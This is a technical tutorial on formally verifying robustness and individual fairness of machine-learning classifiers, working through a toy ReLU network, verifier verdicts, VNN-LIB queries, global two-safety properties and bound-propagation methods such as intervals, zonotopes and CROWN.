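# Formal Verification of Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning Classifiers: Proofs, Disproofs and Counterexamples

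## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. It was first developed for conventional software. The avionics industry, for example, uses it to show that critical aircraft code is free of run-time errors (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to classifiers, which are machine-learning models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might determine whether a photo shows a stop sign, a file is malware, or an applicant gets a loan. A verifier is a program that takes a trained classifier and a specification and tries to prove or disprove that the classifier satisfies the specification. The specification is a formula that defines which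 inputs to consider and what must hold of the classifier's outputs on them.

Writing that formula is harder for a classifier than for most programs. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes factorials, which he could do because mathematics defines the factorial exactly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) contrasts this with recognising cats. People train networks for that task because nobody can define "picture of a cat" mathematically, and without a definition nobody can fully prove a network correct. People can, however, write down partial requirements. The most studied is that a small change to the input should not change the output, so a car should still recognise a slightly vandalised stop sign. Some fairness requirements have the same form. For example, changing only an applicant's gender should not change the decision.

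Testing cannot prove that such a requirement holds. A test checks one input vector, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, while the requirement covers a region of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only be raised by a small fixed amount, lowered by it or left unchanged, the number of variants would have 1,466 digits.

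### The classifier as a fixed function

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters. Once training ends, the parameters are fixed, and the classifier is a function from inputs to labels that one can prove theorems about.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative values into zero. The last layer usually produces one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. With two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough. Urban's lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) present a network with two inputs and two hidden layers as a thirteen-line program made up entirely of sums and if-statements.

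A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, mostly of the form "is feature i at most k?", until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. Random forests typically take a vote among them, while gradient-boosted trees add up their outputs. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, note that tree ensembles are common for tabular data, such as credit or court records.

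The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and is small enough to check by hand:

z = x1 − x2
h1 = ReLU(z)
h2 = ReLU(z − 0.5)
y = h1 − 2·h2 + b

The classifier approves an applicant if the score y is above 0 and declines otherwise. In this example, b = −0.1. The score depends on the inputs only through their difference z, and the two ReLUs divide the range of z into three intervals.

| Range of z | h1 | h2 | Score y |
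|---|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5 | z | 0 | z − 0.1 |
| z ≥ 0.5 | z | z − 0.5 | 0.9 − z |

The score rises to a peak of 0.4 at z = 0.5 and then falls, so the network approves an input exactly when z is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Stability, robustness and accuracy

The perturbation set P(x) specifies which small changes to an input x must not matter. It contains every input that counts as an allowed change of x. Most work defines it by a distance, most commonly the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate: max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all i. At radius ε, P(x) contains every x′ within ℓ∞ distance ε of x. If x has two coordinates, P(x) is a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on x. For an image, every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time.

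A classifier C is stable at x if it gives every input in P(x) the same label as x:

for all x′ in P(x): C(x′) = C(x).

Robustness is stability together with a correct label at x. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella make this distinction, but other papers use the terms loosely. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, call a network locally robust when it gives an image and its perturbed copies the same label, right or wrong, whereas the paper on tensor parallelism requires the correct label throughout. The difference matters when the classifier is wrong at x. A claim is local if it concerns one particular x and global if it concerns every x.

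At the input (0.75, 0.25), the toy network has z = 0.5, so h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and it approves. If each input moves by at most ε, the difference z is largest when x1 goes up by ε and x2 goes down by ε, which gives 0.5 + 2ε, and smallest when they move the other way, which gives 0.5 − 2ε. The network approves only if z is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, which holds on the whole square exactly when 2ε is below 0.4. The decision is therefore stable for every radius below 0.2. This argument is a proof that covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

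The limit is exact, because at radius 0.2 the corner (0.95, 0.05) has z = 0.9 and a score of 0, which means decline. At radius 0.25, the corner (1, 0) has z = 1, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, so y = 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. That corner is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the specification. Whether the network is also robust at (0.75, 0.25) for small radii depends on whether this applicant should have got the loan, which no analysis of the network can reveal.

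Stability alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that approves everybody is stable at every input and every radius, and its accuracy is the share of applicants who deserve approval. The toy network is close to being one. If b changes from −0.1 to 0.1, its lowest score anywhere in the unit square (both inputs between 0 and 1) becomes 0.1, so it approves every applicant there. Ranzato and colleagues, who call fairness "orthogonal to accuracy", report something close to this in practice. They compared their own decision trees with trees that Raff and colleagues had earlier trained for fairness, and observed that the earlier trees were often about as accurate as a constant classifier. The datasets were so imbalanced that giving everyone the majority label produced high accuracy.

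### Proof by looking for a violation

The hand calculation worked because the toy network has one peak and two inputs. Verifiers need a method that does not rely on seeing the function's shape, and nearly all of them start by negating the claim. "For all x′ in P(x), y > 0" is false exactly when "there is an x′ in P(x) with y ≤ 0" is true, so the verifier searches for such an x′. Any it finds is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the original claim.

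At radius 0.15 around (0.75, 0.25), the search is for two numbers x1 and x2 that satisfy all of these at once:

0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.9
0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
y ≤ 0, where y follows from the network's four equations.

The first two lines force z to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. On that range the score is at least 0.1, which contradicts the third line, so the system has no solution, which proves the property. At radius 0.25 the limits are wider, and the same three lines have the solution (1, 0).

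*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines this scheme precisely in a query language that many neural network verifiers share. A query is a list of conditions. It is satisfiable if some input meets all of them and unsatisfiable otherwise, and the solver returns either such an input or the word "unsatisfiable". Because the conditions describe a failure, "unsatisfiable", or UNSAT, means that no input produces that failure.

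Failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. At radius 0.21 the toy network has counterexamples, but they lie in two tiny triangles at opposite corners of the square and cover only 1/441 of its area. A hundred random samples would miss both triangles about four times out of five.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier can return three verdicts on a claim: proved, refuted and unknown. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which runs rival verifiers on the same problems, scores them by these verdicts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A tool therefore gains points by guessing only if it guesses right more than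 15 times in 16.

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the claims and found counterexamples to 1,182, which left 209 without a correct verdict. Proofs are harder to find than counterexamples because a proof must cover every input the claim applies to, while a single bad input refutes it. The organisers' report also covers SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant. It runs a quick search for counterexamples, then tries to bound the network's output, and returns "unknown" if neither works. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, fairly close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs.

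For stability claims, then, "refuted" normally comes with a counterexample, but a disproof is any demonstration that a claim fails. When the claim is about all inputs in a set, a single violating input is a complete disproof, and anyone who can run the classifier can check it. A claim about a rate can't be disproved this way. If x1 and x2 are drawn uniformly at random from the unit square, the toy network (with b back at −0.1) approves exactly 40 percent of the draws. The claim that it approves at least half is therefore false, but no individual input shows this, since one declined applicant is compatible with almost any approval rate. Disproving the claim requires calculating the area of the region where the network approves. Group fairness is also a claim about rates, because it compares approval rates between groups. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*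 (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) refutes such claims by computing bounds on the rates.

An answer of "unknown" means the claim could be true or false. The verifier may have run out of time, or its method may have been too coarse. For example, a quick calculation might show only that the toy network's score stays between −0.5 and 0.7 on the square of radius 0.15. These bounds are correct, but they don't determine the sign of the score, which is what matters. The claim at radius 0.15 does hold, so it would be a mistake to read "unknown" here as a failure of the classifier. Some tools give partial information when they stop early. Silva, the tree-ensemble verifier that Ranzato and colleagues use, outputs a set that is guaranteed to contain every label the ensemble assigns in the region, and possibly others.

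### Soundness and completeness

The value of a verdict depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim in its scope. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete.

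Urban's slides illustrate the trade-off with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. A shopper who rounds each price up to the next euro gets €16. Rounding up is sound because if the rounded total fits the budget, the true total does too. It is also incomplete because a shopper with €15 would wrongly conclude that it might not be enough. In formal methods, this is called a false alarm. Finer rounding removes some false alarms but takes more work.

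Definitions of soundness and completeness vary a little between authors. Boetius, Leue and Sutter define both more strictly. They require a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The stricter requirement on counterexamples is easy to enforce because running the classifier on a claimed counterexample exposes most false ones, whereas invalid proofs are much harder to detect.

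An unsound tool can still be right most of the time. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones by optimisation, and reports UNSAT if the range it has seen contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues count 204 correct UNSAT verdicts and two incorrect results. That is a decent record, but a user cannot determine from it whether the verdict on a particular network is correct.

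No verifier can guarantee both properties for software in general. Henry Rice proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it meets a given requirement, and Urban and Miné conclude that every tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness. A ReLU network is simpler than an arbitrary program because it has no open-ended loops and consists of finitely many linear pieces. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that an exact answer is always possible in principle for such networks when the constraints are also piecewise linear. However, computing it can take too long. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers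 therefore either accept approximate bounds or spend more computing time to achieve completeness.

The condition "given enough time" therefore matters a great deal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks in those words, but the competition's image problems allow a tool about 100 seconds each. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness claims undecided when Kaulen ran it for the 2026 edition. The claims were about six image classifiers trained in a way meant to make proofs easier, and for one of the six the undecided share was 14 percent.

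## Writing robustness and fairness as formulas

With a distance in place of the perturbation set, local stability at radius ε is the formula

for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then C(x′) = C(x).

Individual fairness has the same shape. Ranzato and colleagues start from a similarity relation S, which is a set of pairs (x, x′) of people who count as alike for the decision at hand. A classifier is fair at x with respect to S when

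for all x′: if (x, x′) is in S, then C(x′) = C(x).

Let P_S(x) be the set of everyone similar to x. Then the second formula is, by definition, equivalent to stability on the perturbation set P_S(x), so any program that can prove stability on sets of that shape can also prove individual fairness.

Suppose that x1 in the toy network is a credit score between 0 and 1, and that x2 is a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1. S relates inputs with the same x1. For the applicant (0.5, 0), the set P_S contains two inputs, (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). The network approves the first, where z = 0.5, and declines the second, where z = −0.5, so it is unfair at this input. It declines everyone with x2 = 1, because z is then never above 0. It is fair only at inputs with a credit score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, which it declines whatever the protected attribute.

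Ranzato and colleagues turn the yes-or-no property into a score, the share of people in a test set for whom the classifier is fair. They also point out that a classifier that is fair for a relation S is fair for every smaller relation, so a proof is stronger when S is larger.

### What "same label" leaves out

The principle that similar people should get similar treatment comes from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who stated it for classifiers that may randomise. Such a classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over labels, for example a 70 percent chance of approval. As Ranzato and colleagues report it, the condition is

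D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ δ(x, y) for all x and y.

Here δ(x, y) is a task-specific distance between the two people, ranging from 0 to 1, and D is a statistical distance between the two distributions. The formula is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output may change as the input changes. In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, Kawamoto (2019) multiplies the distance between inputs by an adjustable factor.

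With two labels, D can be the difference between two approval probabilities. If δ is the difference in credit scores, a lender that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their credit score meets the condition exactly. Applicants with scores of 0.50 and 0.52 have a 50 and a 52 percent chance of approval. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions.

A classifier without randomness puts all its probability on one label, so D is either 0 or 1. Dwork's inequality then requires the same label for both members of every pair whose distance is below 1, which covers nearly all pairs. Ranzato and colleagues relax this with a threshold ε. S contains the pairs with δ(x, y) ≤ ε, and the two members of each pair in S must get the same label. Two people at distance ε must therefore get identical decisions, while two people slightly further apart may get opposite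 ones, a jump that Dwork's condition rules out at every scale. However, the threshold version relates directly to the decision an applicant receives, and it has a form that existing verifiers accept.

### Claims about every pair of inputs

Both formulas so far concern one x. ISO/IEC (2023), in the international standard 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks, notes that local properties are the more common choice because they are easier to specify, and that the guarantee does not extend to other samples. A bank that has proved fairness at a thousand past applicants has proved nothing about the next one. The global version covers everyone by making x a variable too:

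for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then C(x) = C(x′).

No useful classifier satisfies this condition on ordinary numerical inputs. Suppose C gives the same label to any two inputs within some distance ε > 0 of each other, and take any two inputs a and b. If the input space is a box, the straight line from a to b stays inside it. Divide that line into equal steps no longer than ε. Each point has the same label as the next, so a has the same label as b. Since a and b were arbitrary, C gives every input the same label.

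The argument extends to any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two separate open parts. Every input with a's label has a ball of radius ε around it with the same label, so these inputs form an open set. For the same reason, so do the inputs with other labels. Since the space is connected, one of the two sets must be empty. Any non-constant classifier therefore has differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close together, on either side of its decision boundary. For example, the toy network approves (0.56, 0.44), where the score is 0.02, and declines (0.55, 0.45), where it is 0.

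Digital images do not form a connected space in the strict sense, since a pixel has only 256 levels. The walk from a to b still works in steps of one level if ε is at least one level. The argument can fail for purely categorical data, because there may be no small steps to take.

Global fairness can be less fragile, depending on its definition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition that compares two people who have different values of a sensitive attribute and differ by at most ε in the rest. At ε = 0, any classifier that ignores the sensitive attribute satisfies it. If ε is above 0 and the other attributes are continuous, the walk works again, changing the sensitive attribute at every step and moving the others by ε. Only constant classifiers then satisfy the definition, even though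 it looks only slightly more demanding than "differ only in gender".

### Making room for a decision boundary

Athavale and colleagues repair the global formula by exempting inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. Many classifiers end in a softmax function, which converts scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(sᵢ) by exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ). The largest of these numbers is the confidence, conf(f(x)). For a numerical feature, d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is the absolute difference between the two values. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values are equal and 1 otherwise. Each feature i has its own tolerance εᵢ, and κ is a confidence threshold.

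The network f has ε-κ-robustness when

for all x and x′: if d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

It has ε-κ-fairness when

for all x and x′: if d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) > 0 for every sensitive feature i, d(xⱼ, x′ⱼ) ≤ εⱼ for every other feature j, and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Non-sensitive categorical features get a tolerance of 0.5, which forces them to be equal. Only one member of the pair has to be confident. With this confidence requirement, the walk from a to b no longer works, because two neighbouring points in the uncertain region near a boundary may both have confidence below κ, and they can then be classified differently.

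We can apply this to the toy network by treating its score y as an "approve" score minus a "decline" score. The confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−|y|)), which peaks at 0.599, when y = 0.4. At κ = 0.55, only approvals with z between about 0.3 and 0.7 exceed the threshold. These inputs are at least 0.2 from the decision boundaries at z = 0.1 and z = 0.9. Moving each coordinate by ε changes z by at most 2ε, so the property holds for every ε up to 0.1.

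The same example shows two weaknesses. At κ = 0.6 no input is confident enough to count, so the formula is true at every ε and carries no information. The confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, so two networks that make identical decisions can get different verdicts. Multiplying y by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the peak confidence to 0.98, and at κ = 0.55 the largest ε for which the property holds falls to about 0.01.

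Another repair adds an output class, written ⊥, that stands for "not robust here". Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, take it from earlier work and formalise it as

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: C(x) = ⊥, or C(x′) = ⊥, or C(x) = C(x′).

Regions with different ordinary labels must now be separated by a strip of ⊥ wider than ε. For ε = 0.05, the toy network could output ⊥ when z is above 0.1 and at most 0.2, and from 0.8 up to 0.9. On inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square, a quarter of its former approvals would become ⊥. A network that always outputs ⊥ also satisfies the formula, so a proof needs to be accompanied by the share of realistic inputs that receive an ordinary label. Boetius and Leue consider the extra class an advantage for meaningless inputs, such as pure noise, because nobody needs a stable label for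 them.

They also formalise a version that drops labels and limits how much any score may change when the input changes by a given amount. Non-constant networks can satisfy it, but a small change in score still flips the decision if the input is close to a boundary.

### Two runs side by side

One run of the classifier on a bad x′ is enough to refute a local claim, because the expected label C(x) is known in advance. A global claim has no fixed reference point, so refuting it takes two runs. For example, the toy network approves (0.56, 0.44) and refuses (0.55, 0.45). Neither decision violates the formula alone, but the two together do. Computer scientists call this kind of property a 2-safety property. It is a type of hyperproperty, which relates several runs of the same program. Security researchers use 2-safety properties to state, for instance, that a program's public output does not depend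 on a secret.

Most verifiers reason about one run of one network. Self-composition gets around this by duplicating the network and treating the result as a single larger one. It takes the pair (x, x′) as its input and returns the pair (f(x), f(x′)). The copies share all their weights and have no connections between them, and only the specification ties them together. For the toy network at ε = 0.01, the verifier gets the four original equations, four more for z′, h1′, h2′ and y′, and these conditions:

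|x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.01
|x2 − x2′| ≤ 0.01
y > 0
y′ ≤ 0

The pair above is a solution and hence a counterexample. If there were no solution, the network would be globally stable at that radius. But the number of inputs and ReLUs doubles, so the worst-case number of on-off combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ (from 4 to 16 here).

Some verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a single inequality on the output, but the set of pairs of nearby inputs is not a box. Boetius and Leue solve this with two small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. The first takes any input x and a shift t whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε, so the possible values of (x, t) form a box. It returns x and x + t, with x + t moved back into the input space if necessary. The second takes the classifier's outputs for both inputs and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the pair is acceptable.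 Both networks use standard components. For example, max(a, b) can be computed as ReLU(a − b) + b. The same construction can express monotonicity, which requires that raising a given input never raises a given output.

### How a VNN-LIB file states the violation

These searches can be written as files in the VNN-LIB language. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models. The example below is a VNN-LIB 2.0 query for the toy network at radius 0.15 around (0.75, 0.25). It omits the version number line that begins a complete file.

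```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. The last line describes a refusal, the opposite of the property to be proved, so "unsatisfiable" again means that the approval is stable.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, object that people have to carry out this negation by hand. The negation is easy to get wrong. Suppose a network with ten classes labels an image as class 3. The claim is that Y[3] stays above all nine other scores, so a violation is an input at which at least one of them equals or exceeds Y[3]. The nine comparisons must therefore be joined with "or". Someone who writes "and" makes the solver search for an input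 at which class 3 comes last or ties for last. An "unsatisfiable" result then looks like a proof of stability, but it shows only that class 3 always outscores at least one other class.

Version 1.0 also had no variables for whole arrays, so the file for a one-line robustness formula on small images runs to a couple of thousand lines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. It could refer only to a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies into one ONNX model before they could state a 2-safety property. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that will be deployed, and that the solver cannot reuse what it derives about one copy for the other. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or precise semantics, and solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants of the language.

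Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on hidden layers. Two copies of the toy network now take a few lines:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
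  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- X[1] V[1]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.01))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= W[0] 0.0))
```

The "equal-to" line declares that both declarations refer to the same model, so the solver can reuse limits derived for one copy on the other. Eight more assertions would keep both inputs inside the unit square. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

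Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and an exact definition of what each query means, which Roy and colleagues have written in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs. The definition does not depend on any particular release of ONNX, which has no formal semantics of its own. Queries must now also declare number types. The word "real" in the files above lets the solver use exact real numbers even though the deployed network rounds its results. Every query still has the form "is there an input such that …?". This form suits stability and individual fairness, but it cannot express what proportion of inputs gets a certain label.

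### Formulas about datasets

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) builds proportions into its formal language. It uses epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in which an agent knows something if it is true in every situation, or "possible world", that the agent cannot rule out. Here the possible worlds are datasets, and a formula is true at a world if the classifier passes the corresponding test on that dataset.

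Let h(x) mean that x really belongs to a given class, as judged by a person, and ψ(x) that the classifier assigns x to that class. Recall, the share of true members that the classifier finds, lies in an interval I when

h(x) ⊃ P_I ψ(x).

The symbol ⊃ restricts the dataset to the rows that satisfy its left side, and P_I tests whether the share of those rows that satisfy ψ is in I. Robustness puts the knowledge operator K in front:

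K (h(x) ⊃ P_I ψ(x)).

K ranges over every dataset reachable by moving each input by at most ε. In Kawamoto's example of a pedestrian detector, the formula with I = {0.9} means that the detector still finds 90 percent of visible pedestrians after the images are perturbed. The inputs may also stay unchanged, so robustness implies ordinary recall.

If no permitted change alters the true class, recall is at least 90 percent on every reachable dataset exactly when at least 90 percent of the images in the class are individually robust, since an adversary can pick the worst change for each image. The logic also covers changes that alter the true class, because h applies to the disturbed image, so an image that people no longer recognise as a pedestrian is no longer counted.

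Writing the property this way led Kawamoto to variants that, as far as the author knew, nobody had formalised. Putting K in front of precision, for instance, expresses a limit on how often a disturbed image causes a false alarm and makes the car brake when nobody is there. The 2019 paper expresses individual fairness in the same logic and keeps the graded Lipschitz form. Neither paper has a method for checking the robustness formulas. Checking a formula without K takes time proportional to the size of a finite dataset, but K ranges over infinitely many datasets, and for photographs h is a human judgement with no mathematical definition. So far, the logic is useful for comparing properties with each other.

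### Stability in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The ISO/IEC standard defines stability more loosely than the formulas above, as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. It pairs a stability property with a stability criterion, and defines a criterion in general as a rule on which a judgement or decision can be based. The property can take a closed form, such as whether the variation is under a given threshold, or an open form, such as how large the stable domain can be. The formula for local stability fits the closed form. In the open form, the result for the toy network at (0.75, 0.25) is that it is stable for every radius below 0.2.

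A draft of the next part of the ISO/IEC series is closer to the yes-or-no version. It defines stability as an AI system's ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

Beyond the formulas, Part 2 requires users to describe the domain, the set of inputs on which the network should work, through clearly defined attributes. For face capture, these might specify that the face is at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70 percent visible. The standard also advises against using stability properties where the expected behaviour is not regular. For example, a classifier that has to detect a single flipped bit ought to change its answer after a tiny change in the input.

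### Choosing S and ε

A verifier takes S and ε as given. A project text from BSI, the British standards body, lists questions an engineer should ask, including which property is desired and how to translate it into terms that formal methods can prove. For some systems, it is easy to identify who knows the answer. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, wrote nine properties for it. One of them, as Cordeiro and colleagues relate, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In lending, who counts as similar is a large part of the dispute about fairness, and the party that writes S may be the one that wants the classifier to pass. By monotonicity, every classifier passes for some S, since every classifier is fair for the relation in which each person is similar only to themselves.

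The relation "identical except for gender" is less trivial, but a classifier that doesn't take gender as an input satisfies it automatically. Kawamoto cites earlier research showing that many seemingly neutral features are statistically related to sensitive ones, so removing the sensitive features often achieves little. If occupation stands in for gender, the classifier can discriminate even though the proof for this S is correct. Detecting this discrimination requires an S that also relates people with different occupations, and someone has to decide which differences in occupation a lender may legitimately consider.

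The ε-κ-fairness formula covers only pairs of inputs that differ in every sensitive feature. Suppose a classifier has two sensitive features, gender and ethnicity, each coded as 0 or 1, and approves exactly when the codes are equal. Changing both features preserves every decision, so the formula holds, but changing gender alone reverses every decision. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by testing one sensitive feature at a time. A formula that lists several at once should require a difference in at least one of them.

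A set that is too large causes the opposite error, a refutation based on an input that matches no real person. Classifiers often represent a category such as colour by one column per value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. If S lets the columns "white" and "black" vary freely between 0 and 1, it includes (0, 0), which describes no one. A tree that approves anybody with a 1 in either column treats all real people alike, but a verifier would call it unfair because it rejects (0, 0). Ranzato and colleagues prevent this by requiring every column to be 0 or 1 and the columns to add up to 1. Their example is not ideal because its small forest also gives different labels to the two real colours, so the verdict "unfair" would have been correct even though it was based on an impossible input.

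In unscaled data, a single ε for all features treats a difference of one year in age like a difference of one euro in income, which is a reason to use separate tolerances. ε can also be too large. If a change within ε can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, a classifier whose output stays the same within ε must be wrong about one of them.

A global claim must also specify which inputs it covers. According to the ISO/IEC standard, this is manageable when features have a meaning, as in air traffic, and harder when they do not, as with pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases the inputs a network will encounter have no precise definition. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, but a proof for that set does not cover realistic inputs outside those regions.

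## Proving stability by bounding a neural network's output

The toy network approves everyone in a region if its lowest score there is above zero. With more than two classes, the same test applies to each margin, which is the expected class's score minus a rival class's score. Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a verifier can often prove the claim with a lower bound L, a number guaranteed not to exceed the minimum. If L is above zero, every score in the region is too, even if L is far below the true minimum.

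If L is zero or less, the true minimum could still be on either side of zero. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) call this outcome inconclusive, and count a robust input that the verifier fails to certify as a false negative. The reasoning comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program approximation from the 1970s. Urban and Miné explain that an analyser replaces the set of things a program can do with a larger set that is easier to compute. Any property that holds for everything in the larger set also holds for the program, but the analyser can raise false alarms.

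This section uses the toy network with b = 0.25 as its running example, with inputs from the whole unit square. Its score is now y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.25, where h1 = ReLU(z), h2 = ReLU(z − 0.5) and z = x1 − x2 as before.

The score is 0.25 when z is at most 0, rises to 0.75 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0.25 at z = 1. The minimum is therefore 0.25, and the network approves everybody. A verifier has to prove this without being given the shape of the function.

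### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval arithmetic gives every input a lower and an upper limit and works out limits for each later value in turn. A weighted sum is lowest when the terms with positive weights are at their lower limits and the terms with negative weights at their upper limits. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to the two limits directly. On the unit square:

z lies between −1 and 1
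h1 lies between 0 and 1
z − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5
y lies between 0 − 2·0.5 + 0.25 = −0.75 and 1 − 0 + 0.25 = 1.25

All of these limits are correct, but the verdict is "unknown". The figure −0.75 combines h1 = 0, which requires z ≤ 0, with h2 = 0.5, which requires z = 1, and no applicant can have both. Interval arithmetic does not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same z. In a deep network the error builds up, because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. The method is still attractive because it is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

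A zonotope preserves part of that dependence. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. The inputs become x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so z = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2. Weighted sums stay exact in this notation. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new noise term for the position between them:

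h1 = 0.5·z + 0.25 + 0.25·e3
h2 = 0.25·z + 0.0625 + 0.1875·e4
y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.25 = 0.375 + 0.25·e3 − 0.375·e4

The two z terms cancel, which they could not have done in interval arithmetic. The score now lies between −0.25 and 1, a much narrower range than before but still too wide for a proof.

### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known members of a family of methods that bound each ReLU by two lines, which need not be parallel. Suppose the input s of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the output is simply s, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0, so these fixed units need no approximation. A unit is unfixed if l < 0 < u, and then

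α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α.

The verifier first computes the bounds l and u for every unit. Then it works backwards from the score and replaces each unfixed ReLU with a line, using the lower line if the unit raises the score and the upper line if the unit reduces it. Once it reaches the inputs, it has a single linear function that never exceeds the score. It can easily find this function's minimum over the input box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

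In the toy network, h1 counts positively and h2 negatively. For h2, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line is 0.25·(z + 1). Therefore

y ≥ α·z − 2·0.25·(z + 1) + 0.25 = (α − 0.5)·z − 0.25.

Since z runs from −1 to 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. For h1 the areas are equal, and both choices give −0.75, no better than intervals. Even the best slope, α = 0.5, gives −0.25, which is too low to prove the property, although the property is true.

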